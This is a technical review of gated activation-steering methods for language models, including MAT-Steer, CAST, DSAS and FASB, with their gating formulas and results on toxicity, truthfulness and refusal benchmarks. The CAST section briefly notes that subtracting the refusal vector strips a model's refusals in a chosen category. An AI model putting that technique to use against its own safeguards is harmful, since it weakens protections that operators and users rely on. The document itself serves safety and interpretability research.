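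People can label presence by reading the text, but measuring leverage requires generating replies with and without steering. Ten steered continuations from each position in a 400-token reply would mean 4,000 generations, plus the unsteered ones for comparison. Leverage also depends on the steering vector, its strength and which other tokens are steered, since steering two tokens may work where steering either alone does not. Under this definition, the base rate therefore depends on the intervention as well as the text.

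There is good evidence that leverage varies between tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that if every push had the same effect, any choice of tokens with the same budget would produce the same average change. In their experiments, gates that steered the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour achieved two to three times the effect of random selection at the smallest budgets. Gates that fired on high uncertainty about the next word did worse than random selection by the same factor, even though a small push could tip an uncertain choice. This may be because most uncertain choices have nothing to do with the target behaviour.

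A gate can also detect a behavior accurately but too late to prevent it. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied replies that get stuck repeating themselves, and located the token where each loop began. They compared simple rules that measure repetition in the text with linear probes on the model's activations. On Apertus-8B-Instruct, one repetition rule flagged 91% of the tokens inside loops, and a probe flagged 87%. The rule's first alarm typically came 230 tokens after the loop had begun, while the probe's came 172 tokens before. AUROC, the usual measure, was above 0.998 for both despite this difference in timing. The probe's advantage didn't carry over to every model, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct its first alarm typically came 108 tokens after the loop had begun.

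An early alarm makes prevention possible, but De Negri and colleagues didn't test whether steering at that point would stop the loop. Their data also contain an equivalent of the quoted slur, namely useful repetition in lists, code and brute-force searches. Human reviewers overturned 17 of the automatic "loop" labels, mostly for replies of this kind. De Negri and colleagues didn't test whether the probes can distinguish useful repetition from a loop.

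### Scoring a gate against human labels

Most steering papers judge a gate by the generated text, which mixes the gate's accuracy with the steering vector's effect. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) tested a gate directly in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. Their method, DSAS, uses a soft gate that scales the steering at each token by how toxic the activation looks. They trained the gate on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, using each sentence's average activation because they had no token labels and it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. They then ran the gate on 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages.

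Within toxic posts, a marked token had a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70–76% of the time, depending on the model. Ranking each post's tokens from highest to lowest gate value and averaging the precision at each marked token measures precision without choosing a threshold. This average was 0.40–0.47, compared with 0.12–0.13 for a random ranking.

So the gate favours the right tokens but is far from exact. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as preferential localization. However, the labels mark where content such as an insult is present, so a gate would score lower for opening on the words before an insult, even though intervening there might have prevented it.

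### How costs set the threshold

Lowering a gate's threshold raises coverage and usually lowers precision. Where to stop depends on what each error costs. Let q be the probability that the current token needs intervention. Firing carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_false, and staying closed carries q × c_miss. Firing is the better choice when

q > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the gate should fire when the estimated probability that intervention is needed is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should fire above 10%.

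For the detector with 90% coverage and 5% false alarms, q is only 27% when it fires. If the two errors were equally harmful, it would be better to switch the gate off. The gate is worth using only if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Some gates are built on an unstated assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, steers a unit if its activation is more likely to have come from the unwanted examples than from the wanted ones. They derive this rule as a 50% threshold on q by assuming that both kinds are equally common. If only 2% of cases need intervention, an activation that fits both kinds equally well has a q of 2%, and steering is justified only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. In practice the implied ratio is lower, because a token gate first filters out much of the harmless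 text. If 27% of the tokens that pass it need intervention, the ratio falls to 2.7.

Few designers can put a number on how bad each kind of error is. Gao sets out an alternative, which is to limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many cases as possible within that limit. De Negri and colleagues do this for repetition loops, but note that a designer might instead limit the miss rate for harmful content, where a miss can be the more serious error.

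The simple formula also treats the harm from each token's error as separate. One unneeded intervention may do nothing to a reply while 20 ruin it, and a miss at the first word of a harmful reply may matter more than all the later ones. Some evidence on how false alarms accumulate comes from speech models that listen while they talk. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) describes a vector meant to be injected when a user interrupts, and tests injecting it at random moments with no interruption. Answer quality fell gradually as the false triggers became more frequent.

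### Partial errors in soft gates

Precision and coverage also work for soft gates if sums of gate values replace counts of firings. An output of 0.3 at a harmless token then counts as 0.3 of a false alarm. Precision becomes the share of all steering that lands on tokens where it is needed, coverage becomes the average gate value at those tokens, and p becomes the average gate value over all tokens. The identity p × precision = b × coverage still holds.

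These averages don't show how the steering is spread across tokens. A gate value of 0.05 at all 400 tokens of a harmless reply adds up to 20, the same as a gate value of 1 at 20 tokens. If damage grows with the square of the steering strength, the weak steering does a twentieth of the harm, but it could do more if the effects of many small changes compound.

A soft gate can also fail without obvious signs. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to their gate's training data, its outputs settled around 0.5 everywhere, and the results approached those of dense steering at half strength. The researchers consider this a safe fallback because it does no worse than having no gate, but such a gate's precision equals the base rate, the same as firing at random.

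They also checked whether the gate's outputs could be read as probabilities. On 600 comments, the outputs differed from the actual frequency of toxicity by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. But half of those comments were toxic. If only 2% of comments were toxic, an output of 0.9 would correspond to about a 16% probability of toxicity. The check also used whole comments, not single tokens.

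### Reading a curve of behaviour against capability

Since token labels are scarce, most papers compare gates by plotting behaviour against capability, for example with toxicity on one axis and perplexity on the other. Each point on a method's curve shows the results at one steering strength. Lower is better on both axes, so the better method has the curve nearer the bottom left. Comparing two curves at equal toxicity shows which method does less damage to capability, and comparing them at equal perplexity shows which removes more toxicity.

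Fereidouni and colleagues make the second kind of comparison by setting limits on perplexity and MMLU. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. Within the limits, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS combined with their gates on units reduced it to 0.48%. This comparison shows only one point on each curve, so if the curves cross, a stricter or looser limit could reverse the ranking.

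Both kinds of error affect the curve's shape. False alarms on the text used to measure capability make the damage rise faster as strength increases. Misses can make the curve level off before toxicity reaches zero, because a hard gate that stays closed adds nothing at that token however large α is. A poor steering vector can produce the same shapes, so we can't be certain of the cause from the curve alone.

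Experiments can show whether moving a gate's threshold is worthwhile. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues made their gate open more readily by giving toxic examples more weight in training. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this gave a worse tradeoff than leaving the gate alone and changing the overall strength of the intervention.

Plotting both axes also reveals gates that barely act. In tests by Eshraghi and colleagues, one of the gates that fired on uncertainty had a 58.6% win rate against the unsteered model at a 20% budget, the best of any gate according to one of the two judges. It also produced one of the smallest changes in behaviour at such tight budgets, and they attribute its win rate to how little it changed.

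## A token gate learned with a sparsity penalty

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MAT-Steer, steers several attributes at once, such as truthfulness, toxicity and bias. It learns a separate steering vector and token gate for each. The method aims to reduce conflict between attributes. For example, a push towards helpfulness can make a model accept a loaded question, while a push against bias can make it refuse to answer. The vectors should interfere less if each acts only at tokens that matter for its own attribute.

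### One gate and one vector per attribute

MAT-Steer acts on the output of attention in one middle layer. For attribute t and a token's activation a, the gate is

G_t(a) = σ(w_t · a + b_t)

The method then adds every vector θ_t, weighted by its gate:

f(a) = a + G_1(a) θ_1 + … + G_T(a) θ_T

Finally, it multiplies f(a) by ‖a‖ / ‖f(a)‖ to restore the original length, so the edit can change an activation's direction but not its length.

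Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", which assumes that there was harm. Suppose the gates for bias and helpfulness produce these values (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Bias score | Bias gate | Helpfulness score | Helpfulness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How" | −4 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.05 |
| "harmed" | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| "the" | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |
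| "market" | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

"Harmed" gets most of the bias vector, "market" gets most of the helpfulness vector, and the other two tokens barely change. Suppose the activation at "harmed" is (3, 4), with length 5, the bias vector is (5, 0), and the helpfulness vector is (0, 5). Adding 0.88 times the bias vector and 0.12 times the helpfulness vector gives (7.4, 4.6), with length 8.7. Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives about (4.2, 2.6).

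The helpfulness vector raised the second unit from 4 to 4.6, but rescaling then cut it to 2.6. So even perpendicular vectors can interfere once the method restores the activation's original length. The vectors here are unrealistically long compared with the activation, but rescaling always multiplies every unit by the same factor, including units that neither vector changes.

### What the training loss rewards

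The training data for each attribute are prompts paired with good or bad responses. Nguyen and colleagues run the model on each prompt and response together and collect the activation at every token. Each activation takes the label of its whole response, so even the activation at the word "the" in a biased answer goes into the bad set.

The main part of the loss, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far the edited bad activations are from the good ones as a group. It doesn't need a good and a bad response to the same prompt. For each attribute, it is

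MMD = ‖ mean of φ(a) over good a − mean of φ(f(a)) over bad a ‖²

Here φ maps an activation into a much larger space, where the average reflects the spread and shape of the group as well as its centre. In practice nobody computes φ. The same quantity follows from a similarity function, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ is now a width, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 2:

MMD = average k(good, good) + average k(edited bad, edited bad) − 2 × average k(good, edited bad)

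A one-unit example shows why the MMD suits a gate. Suppose both good activations are at 3, and the bad ones are at 0 and 3. The MMD is 0.34. Adding 1.5 to both bad activations makes the averages equal, but leaves the bad activations at 1.5 and 4.5, with an MMD of 0.15. No other uniform shift gives a lower MMD. A gate that adds 3 to the first bad activation and nothing to the second brings the MMD to zero. A loss that compared only averages would be equally low for both shifts.

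Three penalties are added to the MMD:

- **On good examples**, the sum of G_t(a)², which discourages editing activations that are already fine.
- **On bad examples**, the sum of |G_t(a)|, the L1 penalty, which discourages opening a gate unless doing so reduces the MMD enough.
- **On pairs of vectors**, the sum of their squared cosine similarities, which pushes the vectors towards right angles.

For question answering, the first two penalties have a weight of 0.9 and the third has a weight of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the first two weights should be equal and searched only over their common value. The slope of G² is 2G and the slope of |G| is 1, so even with equal weights, the pull towards zero at G = 0.1 is five times weaker on a good example than on a bad one. A gate that is slightly open on good text incurs only a small penalty.

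The penalties apply to the bias gate only on the bias data and to the truthfulness gate only on the truthfulness data, so no term directly penalizes the bias gate for opening on a truthful answer about geography or on ordinary text outside the datasets. Its behaviour there depends on how well its linear score generalizes.

### Results

Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of gates and vectors on three multiple-choice tests together: TruthfulQA, Toxigen for toxicity and BBQ for social bias. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, where LITO is an earlier intervention method and DPO is a form of fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers:

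| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.02 | 55.51 | 57.29 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-Steer beat LITO by an average of 3.0 points, though DPO came closer than LITO on Toxigen. Its lead over LITO was smaller on two other models, about 2 points per test on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 to 2.6 points on the chat version of Llama. The comparison may slightly favour MAT-Steer, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned its penalty weights on development data but used the published TruthfulQA settings for the rival intervention methods. Adding MAT-Steer to the fine-tuned model gave scores of 62.83 on Toxigen and 64.41 on BBQ, better than either method alone, but no further gain on TruthfulQA.

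The researchers tested MAT-Steer's open-ended replies on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 scored each reply on the same five scales, and the reply with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.82% of comparisons against LITO, 59.75% against supervised fine-tuning, 62.88% against DPO and 71.56% against Inference-Time Intervention, the method of Li and colleagues. However, averaging all five scores rewards length, since verbosity in HelpSteer measures how long-winded a reply is, not how good it is, as Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORBIT*. They and another group use steering to reduce verbosity on the same data. Some of MAT-Steer's wins could come from longer replies.

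### Which parts of the loss matter

The ablation covers only TruthfulQA and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 |
| MMD alone | 53.82 |
| MMD + orthogonality | 54.37 |
| MMD + penalty on good examples | 55.48 |
| MMD + L1 penalty on bad examples | 56.73 |
| All terms, without restoring the length | 59.88 |
| Full method | 61.94 |

The L1 penalty improves on the MMD alone by 2.9 points, the penalty on good examples by 1.7, and the orthogonality penalty by 0.6. The effect of orthogonality could be noise, because the test set has only about 400 questions. The three penalties together add 6.1 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, and restoring the length adds another 2.1.

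These results support the view that the L1 penalty is useful in training, but they don't establish that it works by making the gates sparse. The penalty could also help by weakening the steering overall. A control that removes the gates and tunes the strength of the same vectors would help test this. Removing the L1 term from the full method would also be useful, since the other terms might make up for its absence.

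### The token-selection table

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the learned gate with simpler ways of choosing tokens. The February 2025 preprint, which preceded the conference version of July 2025, gives these accuracies and labels them as results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Tokens steered | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.06 | 52.27 | 56.71 |
| Random tokens | 54.37 | 53.63 | 55.24 |
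| Last prompt token | 56.14 | 52.38 | 57.04 |
| All tokens | 58.09 | 55.92 | 59.74 |
| MAT-Steer's selection | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

The label can't be right for every row. The base accuracies match those the preprint gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Llama's base accuracy on TruthfulQA is 49.91. The bottom row does match Llama. The all-tokens row matches the Inference-Time Intervention results for Qwen on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but not on Toxigen.

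The learned gate beats steering every token whether the middle three rows come from Llama or Qwen, but the size of its lead is uncertain. If the rows come from Llama, the lead is 3.9, 1.7 and 0.6 points. If they come from Qwen, they should be compared with MAT-Steer's own Qwen results, and the lead grows to 6.3, 4.5 and 2.9 points.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right tokens. If the all-tokens row is Inference-Time Intervention, it differs from MAT-Steer in its vectors and where it acts in the model, as well as in lacking a gate. The random row has a different problem. Steering every token did better than steering random ones on all three tests, so the total amount of steering evidently matters. A fair random control would have to keep that amount equal, as the one used by Eshraghi and colleagues does.

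### What "sparse" means for this gate

A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so MAT-Steer adds at least a small amount of every vector at every token it processes. "Sparse" can only mean that most gate values are small. Small gate values are hard to interpret, because the steering depends on the product G_t(a) θ_t and no term in the loss limits the length of θ_t. The orthogonality penalty uses cosines, so it ignores length.

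When a gate's values are small, lowering b_t by 0.69 roughly halves all of them. If θ_t doubles at the same time, the steering is almost unchanged but the L1 penalty falls by half. Training could lower the penalty this way without steering fewer tokens. The length of G_t(a) θ_t relative to the activation would be a better measure of how much MAT-Steer intervenes than the gate value alone.

Examples from FaithEval, a test with misleading passages, give some direct evidence about where the gates open. One passage claims that the leaves at the top of a tree are there to collect water. Nguyen and colleagues list the five tokens with the strongest total intervention, which include "water", "physiological" and "management". "Water" is central to the false claim, but the other two are less obviously relevant. This list can show that the gate steers some tokens more than others, but not how much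 steering the tokens outside the top five receive.

### Trained on responses, used on questions

Nguyen and colleagues train on the tokens of both prompt and response but apply the steering to the prompt's tokens. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so a question has exactly the same activations whether a true or a false answer follows. When a dataset contains both kinds of answer to the same question, as TruthfulQA does, the question's tokens go into both the good set and the bad set.

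Moving those tokens does little to reduce the MMD, because they already match, and both penalties push the gate to close on them. When the gate opens on a question, this must be mostly due to what it learned from responses, or from data where good and bad examples have different prompts.

In a multiple-choice test, steering the query also makes the same edit for every answer option, so the gate can't respond to whether an option is true. Any gain must come from how the edited question changes the processing of the answers through attention. MAT-Steer's results are therefore better evidence that changing a question's activations can improve answers than that its gate recognizes bad content as the model produces it.

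### Later attempts to use MAT-Steer

Other groups have found much smaller effects. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested MAT-Steer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*. It raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.63 to 49.67, a third of the gain that the original paper reported on Llama-3.1-8B. Inference-Time Intervention scored higher, at 54.29, although it had trailed MAT-Steer by almost 10 points in the original tests on a Llama chat model. MAT-Steer also lowered the model's score on a test of refusing unsafe requests, from 0.491 to 0.420.

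Ghasemi and colleagues tried MAT-Steer on personality traits such as empathy and humour, using Llama-3.1-8B. Replies stayed coherent, but the trait scores were 1.51 and 1.78 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.42 and 1.71 without steering. Their own method reached 3.08 and 3.46. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found MAT-Steer difficult to tune and reported that the second attribute often had little observable effect. They add that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general.

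In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) quote the original study's published results because they could not fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered model scored 89.0 on Toxigen, compared with 48.1 in the original study. They used the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues report only 49.97 for the unsteered chat version. The two groups probably used different test items or presented them differently, so their scores are not comparable.

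No group repeated the original experiment with the same model and data, so these results are not failed replications. All four groups were also proposing competing methods and had less reason to tune MAT-Steer carefully. Still, one would expect weak effects if the penalties closed the gates too far, since a nearly closed sigmoid gate is slow to reopen. Only the original paper reports the 12-point gain on TruthfulQA.

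### How its successors changed the gate

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, has a gate that does reach zero and needs no training. It takes the dot product s_k of the activation with the direction for attribute k and sets

g_k = max(0, −s_k)

If a token's activation already points towards an attribute, its gate for that attribute is exactly zero. If all the gates are zero, the token passes through unchanged. Otherwise, ORBIT rotates the part of the activation that lies in the attributes' shared subspace until it points towards a weighted mix of the active directions. The rotation preserves the activation's length and changes nothing outside the subspace.

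With only one attribute, the rotation acts as a hard gate in practice. The target is the same no matter how small g_k is, so a token with s_k = −0.001 gets the full rotation and a token with s_k = 0.001 gets none.

Ogasawara and colleagues remove the gate but still adjust the push to each token. They move each activation to a chosen position along the steering direction instead of pushing every activation by the same amount, so a token already at that position doesn't move. With an added step that separates overlapping directions, this raised accuracy over their own unsteered model by 15.5 points on TruthfulQA, 6.0 on Toxigen and 10.0 on BBQ. MAT-Steer's published gains are 12.0, 9.5 and 8.5. The baselines differ, so these gains can't rank the two methods, but the result suggests that adjusting the push to each token may not require a trained gate.

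Gurgurov and colleagues also train a gate, but they discourage it from shrinking to zero. They fix the steering directions in advance and learn only the strengths, α = w · h + b, at every layer. They don't use a sigmoid, so a strength can be negative and steer the model in the opposite direction. They train the gates to make the model better at predicting responses that show the wanted attributes. In place of an L1 penalty, they add λ(α − α*)², which pulls each gate towards α*, the best constant strength. Without this term, the gates shrank to almost nothing and performance fell substantially.

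Across nine models and 126 pairings of a language with a behaviour, jointly trained gates scored 82.5 on average, separately trained gates 64.8, and constant steering 49.6. On two Llama models, accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 63.9% with joint gates, 41.6% with constant steering, and 70.7% without steering. The training includes no sparsity penalty, but the gates still seem to act selectively. In the plotted examples, gates trained for a single attribute are active mainly at particular tokens and layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that joint gates preserve knowledge better because they can avoid unnecessary interventions.

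Joint training made the gates in the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model more active at the same places, even though MAT-Steer is designed to prevent conflict by limiting how many vectors act on a token. The average product of two gates' magnitudes rose from 0.08 to 0.46. The gates also pushed in the same direction less often, with matching signs in 39% of cases, down from 71%. The vectors themselves were already close to perpendicular, so an orthogonality penalty would have little effect. But Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs, and steering one strongly affected the other.

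## Gates that fire on a condition, per prompt or per token

MAT-Steer trains its gates and vectors together. A designer can also build them separately, using a detector for some condition, such as a harmful request, to switch on an existing steering vector. The detector can run once on the prompt or on every token as the model generates it.

### CAST: one check on the prompt

CAST, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusing, and the condition vector c picks out the prompts it should refuse. Lee and colleagues extract both from contrasting examples with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For v, they use ordinary instructions followed by a refusing or a complying opening, and average the activations over the opening only. For c, they use 4,050 harmful and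 4,050 harmless prompts, and average over the whole prompt.

To test a new prompt, CAST takes its state h at one chosen layer, projects it onto c, and measures the cosine similarity between the state and its projection p:

s = cos(h, p), where p = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

The gate opens if s falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ. Harmful prompts may score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the model and the layer. Because p lies along c, the formula for s simplifies to |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖), the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The score measures how much of the state lies along c, regardless of sign, so with c = (1, 0), the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to the projection, which changes the scores but keeps this symmetry.

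A grid search therefore has to find the direction of the comparison as well as the layer and the threshold. Lee and colleagues run the training prompts through the model, record s at each layer, and keep the combination with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and coverage). They limit the search to roughly the first half of the layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, built on Llama 3 8B, the best gate opens when s at layer 7 is below 0.048. They choose the strength of v and the layers that receive it by hand.

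CAST makes this check only once, in the pass that reads the prompt. If the gate opens, CAST adds αv in every later pass.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

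| Model | Unsteered | Steered on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
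| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

For comparison, two models with extensive safety training, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B Chat, refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 2–3% of the harmless ones.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. Steering every prompt raised Hermes 2 Pro's harmful refusals by 78.7 points, and CAST raised them by 64.0. If the prompts that the gate missed were no different from the rest, it opened for about 81% of harmful prompts. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for harmless ones. Across the first six models, the estimates are 76–83% for harmful prompts and 0.6–7% for harmless ones. (It breaks down for Qwen 1.5 32B, where CAST produced more harmful refusals than constant steering did.)

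The test was probably easier than real use. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmful test prompts also came from Sorry-Bench. The harmless prompts, such as one asking which continent contains Tunisia, were very different from requests for insults or crime plans. Lee and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", so a reply that helped with a crime but warned of the consequences would count as a refusal.

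### Rules for chosen categories

A designer may want to refuse some subjects and not others. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. They then built a condition vector for each category, using the other categories and the original prompts as negative examples. Many of these prompts are harmless, such as one in the legal category that asks for three aspects of copyright law.

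The gates combine like conditions in a program. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" opens the gate when either check succeeds, and each check can use its own layer and threshold. Subtracting v instead of adding it removes refusals in a category. Lee and colleagues found that rules that add refusals can conflict with rules that remove them. When they removed refusals in one category, the refusals they had added in another became less reliable.

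Reversing the comparison opens the gate for exactly the prompts that previously left it closed. A health assistant can then refuse everything that is *not* about health, without a list of other subjects. This also worked for four kinds of prompt absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was far in meaning from the others. A model limited to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one limited to legal opinions, presumably because hate speech is easier to distinguish.

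### Sensitivity to the settings

Lee and colleagues write that CAST is "highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters". Useful thresholds differed between models, lying between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. In Hermes 2 Pro, the legal gate opens when the score at layer 4 is below 0.021, and the hate speech gate opens when the score at layer 7 is above 0.029. With thresholds this close to zero, a small shift in the scores could open or close the gate for many prompts.

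Two later groups found such failures when they used CAST as a baseline. It is unclear how carefully they tuned a rival method, but their results suggest that a gate chosen by grid search on one set of prompts may not work well on another.

### DSAS: a probe that scales the signal at each token

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who first posted DSAS in December 2025, replace the single yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. If T is any steering method and g is the gate, the new state is

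h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

When T adds a vector λv, this becomes h + gλv, the gated equation with a soft token gate. T can also be a method that does more, such as LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift each unit.

The gate is a logistic probe, g = σ(w · h + b), with separate weights for each layer. A probe trained on thousands of units but only 32 unwanted and 32 control sentences can separate the two groups by chance, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first use PCA to reduce the activations to five dimensions. At inference, the probe needs little more than one dot product per token and layer.

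The target sentences define where the steering should lead, while the control sentences are examples on which the gate should learn to stay closed. For toxicity, ordinary non-toxic text can serve as both. If the goal is to make the model refuse one subject, the targets are refusals, but the controls should be ordinary sentences about other subjects. If the refusals were also used as controls, the gate could learn to open on everything that isn't a refusal.

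The gate also adjusts to its own effects. If steering in an early layer has already moved a token away from the unwanted region, the probes in later layers tend to give that token a lower value.

In their main test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues looked for the lowest toxicity each method could reach while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. CAA is contrastive activation addition, the dense method of Panickssery and colleagues. MERA and AlphaSteer are other methods that adapt the steering to the input.

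| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Adding DSAS improved both steering methods on all three models. Much of the benefit comes from being able to steer harder. At the same overall strength, the gate leaves slightly more toxicity than dense steering, but it protects other text well enough that λ can go up. The lead over CAST is less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST did better than LinEAS with DSAS, while on Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than plain CAA. (Fereidouni and colleagues later added their gates on units to both CAST and DSAS.)

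In a second version, gradient descent trains the gate and the LinEAS map together. The loss rewards making unwanted text resemble the target text, and a penalty discourages changes to the control sentences. Without that penalty, the gates drifted to nearly 1 (fully open) everywhere. One variant replaces the sigmoid with a ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative scores, so the gate can close completely. This variant reached 5.2%, 1.6% and 12.9% toxicity on the three models, about the same as the version with separately trained probes.

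A demonstration with bananas as the forbidden subject shows that the gate can control when steering happens but can't repair a poor steering vector. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, all three dense methods changed the subject, two of them to computer code, while the same methods with DSAS continued the story. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, all the gated versions avoided bananas, but CAA with DSAS did so by producing nonsense about text files.

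### The same gate in an image generator

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried DSAS on DMD2, a model that generates an image from a text prompt in a single step. They aimed to blur an image if it contained a chosen subject, as a stand-in for hiding sensitive content. For each of six subjects, including bananas, castles and astronauts, they trained on 32 prompts and tested on 16 new prompts that mentioned the subject and 16 that did not.

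The blurring score was how closely each image matched the phrase "A blurry image", and the preservation score was its similarity to the unsteered image. Plain CAA blurred images of the chosen subject and other images equally. With DSAS, images of the chosen subject became much blurrier as the steering strength increased, while the others stayed closer to the originals.

DSAS usually blurred the whole image. It only occasionally blurred the banana and left the table sharp, which a gate with a value for each position in the image could do in principle. In this experiment it therefore behaved more like CAST's gate, acting on the image as a whole. Each probe had learned from averages over whole images, which contain no information about where the object is.

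### Going back to rewrite

A token gate may not detect a problem until the model has generated some of the problematic text. *Steering When Necessary* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), which then deletes the last few tokens and generates them again with steering on.

FASB builds on the attention-head probes of Li and colleagues. The 24 heads with the most accurate probes supply both the detector and the steering vectors. After each new token, FASB averages the 24 probes' estimates that the answer has gone wrong. Call this average d. If d exceeds a threshold β, FASB does the following:

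1. It discards the last 10 tokens.
2. It sets the steering strength to r = d × α.
3. It regenerates from that point, steering those heads at every later token.

With β = 0.5 and α = 60, for example, a score of 0.7 triggers steering at strength 42, and a score of 0.45 triggers no steering. Each reply that triggers steering requires generating about 10 extra tokens. A chat service that displays text as the model writes would also have to hold back the latest 10 tokens or remove words the user had already seen.

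Gan and colleagues designed the method for truthfulness, where it is often hard to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer falsely. If asked for the capital of the United States, a model might answer correctly, say New York or say Paris, and they argue that these answers need no steering, some steering and strong steering, respectively. When they applied their probes to only the questions in TruthfulQA, most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together for fine distinctions in how much to steer.

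These are the results on TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| CAST | 67.7% | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| FASB | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |

FASB's answers were about as truthful as those from Inference-Time Intervention, which steers every answer, and more of them were informative. One would expect this, since FASB leaves good answers alone. CAST did worse than no steering, but Lee and colleagues designed it for harmful requests, which are easier to recognize from the prompt.

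The probes and vectors from TruthfulQA also helped on other factual questions. On a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they raised the score from 49.5 to 59.3, while Inference-Time Intervention raised it to 56.5.

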